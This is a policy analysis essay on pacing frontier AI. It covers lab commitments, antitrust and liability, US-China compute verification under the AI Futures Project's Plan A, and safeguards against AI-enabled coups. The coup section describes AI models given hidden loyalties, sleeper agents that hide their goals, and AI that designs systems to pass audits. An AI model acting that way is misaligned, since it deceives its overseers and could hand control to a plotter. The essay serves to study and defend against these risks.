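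In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for AI laws and lists what Anthropic is doing voluntarily. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, a national law that would override the states' own rules. thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and draws other companies along, when it could spread good practices just as well from second place. The claim about second place is persuasive if customers and recruits would still notice a company slightly behind, but less so if only the leader's example counts. There is no good evidence on that yet.

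### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's steps on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the embedded evaluators would have permanent access similar to that of employees. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.

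Such evaluators could make a pause much easier to sustain. An evaluator with access to the compute records could notice within days that a company had secretly resumed training, which a test of a finished model cannot reveal. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this shortens the delay during which a company benefits from cheating. The evaluators could also tell other companies whether the limit has been respected without revealing how capable a model is. That would avoid much of the information problem in the older race model.

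So far, however, evaluators have no common speed limit to check. Their independence also depends on who selects and pays them, and on whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes. The redactions in METR's review illustrate the difficulty. Other warning signs would be evaluators getting access only after a release, or leaving without being able to explain why.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September, has a similar gap. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump. As Gan describes it, each company will have internal controls on its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't require companies to publish the audits or limit how fast they develop AI.

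Audits could still reduce risk by making companies spend more on safety. Gan tests this by raising each company's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, because the companies use up part of the gain by racing faster. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the probability falls to 4%. The accord is therefore more a promise of internal discipline than a slowdown. Its text mentions turning the four layers into law, but that alone would still let each company choose its own speed.

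### Antitrust law

Companies that want to go further may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement for competition against its harms, but they condemn some agreements automatically, including those in which competitors agree to limit output. A coordinated pause looks very much like one of these, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

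The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is designed. A company that decides entirely on its own to pause has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. A contract between competitors carries the most risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes one in which competitors hire an outside tester, notify one another of failures and pause certain work. Felstead considers it safer for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The features that make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

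Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. The US Supreme Court has rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, but a company relying on that would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint cites the executives' public replies and the employees' statement from July. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, and they say that the companies could ask for safety rules or an exemption, according to Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit*. The claim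 may well fail, because publicly supporting someone else's proposal is very different from making a contract. But the threat of such lawsuits could discourage companies from even discussing a pause.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports Altman's reply that companies need not wait for one before they start. Altman is right about evaluators and safety research, which need no waiver, but an agreed speed limit probably does need one. The simplest solution would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a defined danger threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. His earlier article in Lawfare suggests an exemption like the one for sharing cybersecurity information. Alternatively, the Justice Department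 and the Federal Trade Commission could state in guidance that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety work.

### Conditional promises, liability and insurance

A company can also promise to slow down if others do. Anthropic did this in mid-2026, saying it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a promise is easy to make and protects the company from being overtaken. But every company can wait for the others to act first, so the most reluctant one decides the outcome.

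A graded promise would work better. For example, a company could offer to cut capability research by a fifth once firms with half of all frontier compute have done the same, and by more as others join. This wouldn't need many participants at first. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. But if the two stopped completely while open models kept improving at their current pace, those models would catch up within months. The promise therefore needs a clause that lets participants speed up again when an outsider's models come within a set distance of theirs. Lawyers should check even this version, because matching public promises can look like an agreement.

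Liability doesn't require companies to reach an agreement. If a company had to pay for all the harm it might cause, it would have a reason to slow down regardless of what its rivals did. Gan's model gives a rough idea of the potential effect. If each company counted the full hazard from its own research instead of a third of it, the share of compute used for research would fall from 50% to about 3%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%.

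In practice, liability would achieve far less, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion. There may also be no functioning court after a loss of control.

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay before anything goes wrong, and insurers could charge less to companies that comply with a pause. But insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there are none from an AI catastrophe. They would probably also cap their cover far below the possible damage. Liability and insurance therefore work better for frequent, moderate harms, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, and are a poor replacement for a speed limit, though they can support one.

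### Whether a pause protects the leaders

Some critics see the calls for restraint as an attempt by the leading companies to protect their position. *China Daily* compares the proposed agreement to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing who was invited. Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, worries more generally about safety measures that reduce competition between AI providers.

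The race models partly support this objection. Gan's common rule preserves the companies' relative positions and raises their joint value, but the calculation leaves out what customers lose. Fewer competitors also look safer in Gan's base case, where the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers. Following these results alone would lead to one or two very powerful companies, which may reduce the risk of an accident but increases the risk that a few people take control.

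Some designs reduce this danger. The limit can apply only to the most capable models, so that smaller companies can catch up. It can cover capability research but let companies keep competing on price and customer service, and it can expire unless a public body renews it. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. New entrants would benefit too. In practice, companies would keep some findings secret, and foreign competitors would also read the published ones.

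Regulators can also watch how companies use the compute that a pause frees. A company that does less capability research has more chips for its customers, so service should improve or prices should fall. If the companies instead raise prices and leave chips idle, regulators should suspect ordinary collusion.

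## Agreeing and verifying a slowdown between states

If only American companies slow down, Chinese developers can catch up, and vice versa. Governments can legally require their own companies to slow down, which also removes the antitrust problem. But governments race for much the same reasons as companies, and no court can force a great power to keep a promise. An agreement between governments therefore needs a way for each side to verify that the other is complying. Most proposals focus on compute because inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas.

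### How Plan A would work

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and better known as Plan A. It is a year-by-year scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best people in every field, from 2030 to 2040. The US government always chooses well, because the scenario describes the best course open to it. China and everyone else pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

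In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains why China might agree. Its leaders have their own worries about losing control of AI, and they are behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. The agreement would then go through six steps:

1. Both governments declare their compute, and inspectors compare the declarations with the chipmakers' sales records.
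2. All countries stop training new models. Existing models keep running for customers.
3. The chips move to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other side check what they do. Auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips go to the same places.
4. After long negotiations, training resumes, but companies have to publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models.
5. Both countries work under the same ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same time. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those models for research on making more powerful AI safe.
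6. If the agreement collapses, each side destroys its data centres before the other can take them.

Open research is the most unusual part of Plan A. *Total research transparency would be nice*, which describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, says openness would let people find out which methods are frightening and stop using them. Publication also removes much of the reason to race, as Gan found for companies. The model weights would stay secret, partly because a covert project could use them to speed up its own research.

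The destruction of compute relies on where the data centres are. Under the deal, China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move in on the Chinese data centres, and China would rather destroy them than hand them over. The American data centres in Mongolia would be just as exposed to China.

The pause is temporary because the agreement becomes harder to sustain over time. As *Introducing Plan A* points out, arms control treaties tend to collapse within a few decades, and a covert project gets further every year. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers could eventually train a model that now requires a data centre the size of a small city, and inspectors could no longer find everyone capable of training one. The aim of Plan A is therefore to finish the safety research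 within ten to twenty years.

### Checking what the chips do

New chips are the easiest to control. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can count the chips before they leave the factory. Most existing chips are in very large data centres, which inspectors can find using satellite images and electricity records. They would trace the rest through sales records, from one customer to the next.

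During the pause, inspectors have to distinguish running a model from training one, which they can't do just by knowing where the chips are. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data to keep their work in step. Chips that answer customers' questions work in much smaller groups, and text answers take up little bandwidth. Inspectors can therefore restrict the connections between groups of chips so that a data centre can still serve customers but cannot carry out a large training run. Some post-training would be harder to exclude, because it consists largely of having the model generate answers, which resembles ordinary use.

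Once training resumes, inspectors have to check individual jobs instead. In one method, the operator keeps a sealed record of every job, and inspectors re-run a random sample on chips that both sides trust. If the operator has falsely described 1% of the jobs, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false entry. But the sample covers only recorded jobs, so a separate device has to monitor the network for unrecorded ones.

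| Check | What it reveals | State in late 2026 | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Number of new chips and their first buyers | Companies keep them, and export officials already use some | Resale through front companies |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large data centres | In use | Many small or underground sites |
| Visits, serial numbers and seals | Whether declared chips are still in place | Routine at nuclear sites, but new for AI chips | Delayed visits, swapped chips |
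| Restricted connections between chips | Whether a large training run is possible | In development | Training methods that need less communication |
| Re-running sampled jobs | Whether the operator's records are true | In development | Jobs left out of the record |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Hidden projects | In use | Secrecy and threats against staff |

The missing technology is mostly equipment that inspectors would need inside data centres. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that it would take one to two years to get ready. That may be optimistic, since the equipment has to resist tampering by a government that owns the building and has a strong incentive to cheat. A sensible test would have one team operate a data centre and try to hide a training run while another team inspects it. Governments could do this now without a treaty, and the result would show how long after deciding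 to pause they would be able to verify it.

### How much a covert project could do

According to *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario's forecasters think governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has 20 million AI chips, the untraced 1.5% would be 300,000. Barnett's figure for training a frontier model is 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so the untraced chips could be enough to train one. But they would be hard to hide in one place. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, together they would need 420 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. A covert project would probably have to spread its chips over many sites, which would slow down training.

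A worldwide average can hide a larger problem in one country. If all 300,000 missing chips belonged to a country that owned 3 million, that country would have hidden 10% of its stock. Smuggling makes this a practical concern. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which had forecast that smuggled chips would provide 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and rented data centres abroad nearly a third. Inspectors could find the rented chips in their host countries, but the sales records of smuggled chips may end at a front company.

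The forecasters calculate that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Gan's race model, in which research speed grows with the square root of compute, allows a rough check. With 1.5% of the chips, research would run at 12% of full speed, so work that takes 18 months with all the chips would take about 12 years. With 7% of the chips, it would take less than six. A decade is a reasonable estimate if the hidden share is only 1.5%, but if inspectors miss a few more percentage points, the time could be cut in half.

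The calculation also leaves out the help a covert project would get from the agreement itself. Under Plan A, the covert project's researchers could read every new algorithm that the legal companies publish. Plan A acknowledges that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that its estimates remain very uncertain.

Their main reply is that a hidden project matters less when everybody else has better AI. By the mid-2030s, a group with 100,000 hidden chips would face governments with far more capable models, which could help find the group or defend against it. A covert project would also need specialists, electricity and cooling equipment. Inspectors should look for well-known researchers who stop publishing, unexplained power use, and chips that appear in factory records but in no data centre.

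### Where the plan could fail

Plan A would have both countries build many more data centres, under inspection, to keep the legal AI ahead of covert projects. If the agreement breaks down and the data centres survive, the race restarts with much more compute than before, which the researcher Tom Davidson calls the plan's "dry tinder" problem.

Suppose compute grows 64-fold during the agreement. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, research would restart at eight times its original speed. If both sides destroyed 90% of their chips, it would still be about 2.5 times as fast, and they would have to destroy more than 98% to return to the original speed. Each side would also have to believe that the other will destroy its chips. A government that plans to leave the agreement could remove chips beforehand, or hope that its rival hesitates to destroy equipment worth hundreds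 of billions of dollars.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts much of this. He argues that building more data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious threat, verification works, and both sides can rely on the destruction. Nobody has tested the last two conditions, so a cautious version of Plan A would keep total compute roughly constant until inspectors had several years of good results. That would leave the legal AI with a smaller lead over a covert project.

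Plan A also lacks a clear procedure for disputes. If one side objects to the other's research, the two would talk and perhaps agree to ban it. That works for a difference of opinion but not when inspectors suspect cheating and the host denies it. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, consultations and a vote could take no more than 24 days. That delay was tolerable because uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find long afterwards. An operator can delete a model or a log within minutes, so an AI agreement would need access to declared sites within hours, with the chips switched off until the inspectors arrive. It would also need a technical panel with members from neutral countries and a list of consequences if the host still refuses.

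Even clear evidence helps only if officials act on it. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that Plan A is the best published blueprint, but that its weakest point is the conduct of the people in charge, who can see a warning and explain it away. In 1979, for example, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some American scientists found plausible for years, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

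Most alarms about rare events are false, so officials who doubt a warning are often right. The agreement can still require them to respond to a report, whether or not they believe it. For example, a named official could have three days to order an inspection or give written reasons for refusing, and the other government would see the response. This would make inconvenient reports harder to ignore, though it would not stop a leader who is determined to ignore them.

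A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that the scenario never considers that the US government might take over the AI companies, although frightened voters could well demand it and the government has legal powers it could use. A takeover would give inspectors fewer parties to watch, but it would also make it easier to seize power.

### A long halt, threatened sabotage or a coalition of middle powers

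In November 2025, MIRI researchers including Scher and Barnett published a draft treaty for a much longer halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which the American state laws begin to apply. Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model), or the equivalent, would have to place them under monitoring. Smaller collections can be ignored because even 16 of these chips, running at a realistic speed, would need about five years to reach the training limit. The treaty would also forbid research that makes training much more efficient, since such research would let smaller collections of chips produce dangerous models.

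The draft avoids the dry tinder problem, and a fixed limit is easier to check than a ceiling that keeps moving. But inspectors would have to find many more small sites, and a covert project would be more dangerous because no legal AI would stay ahead of it. A ban on research also means policing what scientists write and discuss, which is harder to verify and more open to abuse than counting chips. Plan A predicts that even a well-run permanent pause would collapse within about a decade. It concedes that a halt would be better if the agreement proved stable and more capable AI did little to help safety research.

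Both plans begin with declaring the chips, stopping large training runs and admitting inspectors. They differ only on whether and when to resume training, so governments can fund the inspection technology and negotiate the first steps before settling that disagreement.

Deterrence does not require an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, in which a state that tries to gain a decisive lead through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference with training, go on to cyberattacks on power supplies and cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage both sides from racing for such a lead. Plan A also considers sabotage of China's programme as a fallback, called Plan B, according to a summary by the Japanese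 company TIMEWELL.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is hard to mistake for anything else. AI progress is gradual and largely invisible from outside, so a government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI projects may attack too late or for no reason. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and rates that loss at 100 and the harm from sabotage, including the risk of war, at 5. Waiting has an expected loss of 10, so it attacks. If inspections lower its estimate to 2%, the expected loss falls to 2 and it waits. Deterrence therefore works better with some of the same verification that an agreement would need. Without that verification, the threat may lead to the war between great powers that planners want to avoid. If the rival has copies of its models elsewhere, sabotage also only delays it.

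Middle powers could act even if Washington and Beijing refuse. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies produce most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply essential materials. Their governments could agree to allow the sale and servicing of these products only for customers who accept inspections, and to refuse to host data centres for developers who do not. Existing chips would keep working, so the pressure would take years to build, and China would have a stronger reason to make its own machines. Most of these countries also depend on the United States for defence or on China for trade, and either power could punish them one at a time.

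A coalition is therefore unlikely to stop the two leaders by itself. It could still develop inspection equipment, train neutral inspectors and prepare a treaty text before a crisis. Middle powers have good reason to do this because Plan A gives them little say. In *Introducing Plan A*, other countries become observers who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to models and a share of the wealth.

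### Why some treaties lasted and others failed

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons, is the closest precedent for verification between rivals. From 2011 it limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The two countries exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. This worked for nearly a decade, although each government assumed the other would cheat if it could.

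New START's decline had little to do with its inspection methods. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement should therefore include remote monitoring that continues when inspectors cannot visit. It also needs protection from unrelated disputes, for example through a long notice period during which the chips stay under seal.

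The Iran deal failed even faster. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. President Trump nevertheless withdrew in 2018, little more than two years after the deal took effect, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The deal was a political commitment that the US Senate had never approved as a treaty, so a new president could leave with few legal consequences. Verifying that one party is complying doesn't guarantee that the other will stay in the agreement. China would have to consider what would happen to its data centres in Canada if a new American president withdrew from a slowdown agreement.

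The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but provides no routine way to check compliance. This made it easier for the Soviet Union, which had helped draft the treaty, to expand its programme secretly until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it doubted that inspectors could tell weapons research from ordinary biology and feared that inspections would expose its companies' secrets. An AI agreement would face the same difficulties, since useful and dangerous research look alike and companies guard their methods. But it would be easier to verify in one respect, because large-scale training requires a great many specialised chips, whereas a small laboratory can grow a pathogen.

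The most successful of these precedents is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries have phased out almost 99% of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined. A fund helps poorer countries pay for the change, and members restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so joining was better than staying out. Governments can also tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list without a new round of ratification. This flexibility matters even more for AI, because a limit on training compute that makes sense today could be far too loose in three years.

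The Montreal Protocol was also violated in secret. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. China then tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. The case is encouraging because independent scientists found the violation and the government responded. But finding it took about six years, even though the chemical could be measured in the air, and a hidden data centre leaves no comparable global trace. Companies also had substitutes for the banned chemicals, while a country that gives up more powerful AI has no equivalent substitute. Plan A tries to fill this gap by letting everyone use the permitted models.

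### The US-China talks of 2026

The real negotiations are at a much earlier stage. At their summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first exchange took place in September during trade talks in the United States.

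After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they had established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements, neither of which mentions inspections, shared information about compute or limits on training.

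No public report seems to confirm that the November round took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the confirmed date. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It added that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who had led the September exchange, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

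Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that rely on AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Without a written text, officers have no definition of which decisions the agreement covers, and neither side can check whether the other is following it.

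Both countries are also far from the attitudes that Plan A requires. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The Free Press Journal quotes Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee for AI strategy, as saying that "development is paramount". Gao would restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals or go beyond their design limits, but not AI progress in general. He was responding to American executives who want to slow down, and his government might see a binding offer of equal limits differently. Still, his position is evidence against the assumption that China would accept a tie because it is behind. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept any restraint.

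The talks also depend on trade relations. Bessent and He have the authority to make bargains, and their teams meet regularly, so it was convenient to add AI to their agenda. But in November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry called this a breach of the two leaders' understandings. The Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao, quoted in TAG24, suggests discussing chip exports separately to improve the atmosphere. Separate discussions may help a dialogue about testing or incidents, but they would not work for long with a plan like Plan A, in which everything else depends on joint control of the chip supply.

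The incident channel is a more realistic start. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that both countries first need laws that make major AI companies report serious incidents at home. They then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and employ technical staff to do it. The United States still has no federal law requiring such reports.

The channel's usefulness would depend on the threshold for using it. Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent that enters a system in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. Triolo's lower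 threshold would produce more messages, but regular use would give both sides practice before an emergency.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has also called for common definitions and mandatory reporting. The two governments could begin by listing about ten sample incidents and marking which ones each would report. They could then send each other fictional reports at irregular times and measure how long a technical official in the other capital takes to reply.

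## Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power

Enforcing a slowdown gives governments more control over AI companies, and a head of state could abuse that control. Company executives could also abuse the AI systems they already run. Past coups needed many willing people, and AI could remove that need.

### Why coups have needed many people

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor. The elected government fled, and workers began a general strike. Trains stopped, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to pay him. He gave up within a week. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many obeyed half-heartedly, and within three hours enough lawmakers had got inside to vote against the decree.

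Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions can be enough if they keep other units from intervening. But coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Plotters would have to persuade many people, any of whom could refuse or report them.

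AI that can replace soldiers, officials and engineers would spare plotters this effort. With such systems, Kapp could have run the ministries without civil servants, and the strike would have hurt him far less. A new ruler could later use AI to replace even the allies who had helped. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, which is well beyond the models of 2025. Solving the AI control problem would not remove the danger, because a perfectly obedient AI can obey a plotter.

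### Three risk factors

Leaders could demand AI systems that obey them personally. Suppose an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots would then carry out an illegal order in some disputes. Presidents and chief executives have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, so this could begin without a plot. Even without robots, a loyal AI workforce could help a leader target opponents by selectively applying legal powers that governments often lack the staff to use fully.

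Someone could also give an AI system a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve an institution but works for another person. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the most likely to do this. A chief executive could order the company's AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. An army might eventually buy drones with the same hidden loyalty. Testing the drones at purchase could be too late, because the AI that designed them would already be trying to make them pass.

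Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goal until they can act on it. In 2025 this deception was crude and easy to discover, and building such a model took a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. If AI does the research instead of people, fewer colleagues will be there to notice.

A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's. They could use it to plan a political strategy, hack the army's drones or design weapons for an automated factory. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up research, those months could give them a very large lead. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because the auditors would have weaker tools than the people they audit.

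Forethought calls the risk alarmingly high and thinks countermeasures could make it very low, but gives no probability for either. Three of the four military routes to seizing power depend on armies replacing a substantial number of soldiers with machines, which none has done. The fourth, in which somebody secretly builds a private force of drones or robots, doesn't require the official army to automate. Governments are spending heavily on military automation, though. The US administration's 2027 budget request included $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Most of these drones will still need human operators, so there is time to set rules before that changes.

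### Safeguards inside AI companies

Developers can publish rules on what their models may do and train the models to follow them. Forethought wants these rules to make models obey the law and refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or insert a hidden loyalty. Hidden loyalties need their own rule because inserting one may be legal. Governments can demand such rules when they buy AI.

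The two leading developers have adopted parts of this. In its constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out mass surveillance and any use of its models to erode participation in civic processes. In April 2026 OpenAI also said it opposed concentrating power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), though a statement of principles does not by itself restrain anyone.

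A model may not follow its published rules, as Anthropic concedes in *Claude's Constitution*, and the company can change them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi points out that the constitution doesn't settle who has to approve a change. A company could fix this by announcing each change several weeks ahead and requiring the consent of directors the chief executive cannot dismiss.

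Rules for the public version of a model also do little to restrict use by a company's own staff, which Mehta counts among the least governed uses of AI. Some employees work with models that have few safeguards, and a chief executive could demand unmonitored access to one. Forethought therefore recommends that companies log all internal use, require several people to approve access to unrestricted models, and apply both rules to the most senior executives. The logs matter because a plan to take power may become visible only over many sessions. A single request may look harmless, such as one for help with lobbying, which is legal.

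Companies can also divide the development of a model among several teams and have more than one person review all code. After training, they can store a digital fingerprint of the weights in several places. Even a tiny change to the weights produces a different fingerprint, so checking it would reveal later tampering, though not a loyalty that somebody inserted during training.

Companies would have to adopt these limits, and regulators could make them compulsory. The laws in California, New York and Illinois already cover internal use, but a bloodless seizure of power could fall outside their definition of a catastrophic risk.

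Detecting a loyalty instilled during training requires an audit. In a 2025 experiment that Forethought wants researchers to build on, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The result is encouraging for audits with deep access, but the teams were looking for a flaw that human researchers had planted. A loyalty designed by an AI far more capable than the auditors' own AI could be much harder to find.

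Auditors should therefore see the training data, the code and the record of changes to it, and be able to use AI about as capable as the company's. Companies would have to grant this access, and governments can require them to. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do these audits if they get that much access. The yearly audit in Illinois would cover hidden loyalties only if the company's own framework covers them.

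### Safeguards in the armed forces

Defence ministries can buy autonomous systems from several suppliers so that no single company can subvert the whole force. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of delivering systems secretly loyal to the same plotter. With one supplier, the plotter has a 5% chance of controlling the whole force. With three independent suppliers of equal size, the chance of controlling at least two-thirds of the force falls to about 0.7%, but the chance of controlling at least one-third rises to about 14%.

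Buying military drones from three suppliers helps if a plotter needs most of the force to seize power, but makes matters worse if a third of it could win before the rest react. Since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, ministries should keep each supplier's share small and make sure the other units can resist it. The suppliers also have to be independent, because if all three use the same company's AI to design their drones, a hidden loyalty in that AI could spread to all the drones.

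Military AI could also refuse unlawful orders, as human soldiers should. Developers would have to train it to do so, and defence ministries would have to accept such refusals. Forethought suggests a possible ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens at home, which would leave only human soldiers to deal with an uprising. An army could also put small groups of robots under different officers, or require several officials to approve any order to a large group and let a court veto it. Every system should have an off switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

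Getting multiple approvals could take too long in a battle against a foreign army. A ministry could reduce this problem by requiring them only for operations inside the country, where a coup would take place, and for changes to the software that enforces the requirement.

In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for military AI in its draft of the yearly defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous systems and shut them down, and would require the systems to record how they selected targets. It would also bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. However, the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival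 bills. Human control helps when a machine malfunctions, but it does much less to prevent a seizure of power by the people who control the machines.

The draft isn't law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran. Its prospects have improved since Democrats won both chambers in November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill the AI rules draw on, will chair the committee from January. But the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

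### Strong AI for legislatures, courts, auditors and the press

Oversight bodies need strong AI to keep up with governments that use it. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that AI could be an excellent monitor. Because an agency could erase the monitor's memory after each inspection, the monitor could safely read more secret material than any human inspector. Officials also couldn't hide wrongdoing from it in a huge volume of documents. For example, an inspector's office could have such a monitor read every search made with a police surveillance system and report only those aimed at journalists or opposition politicians.

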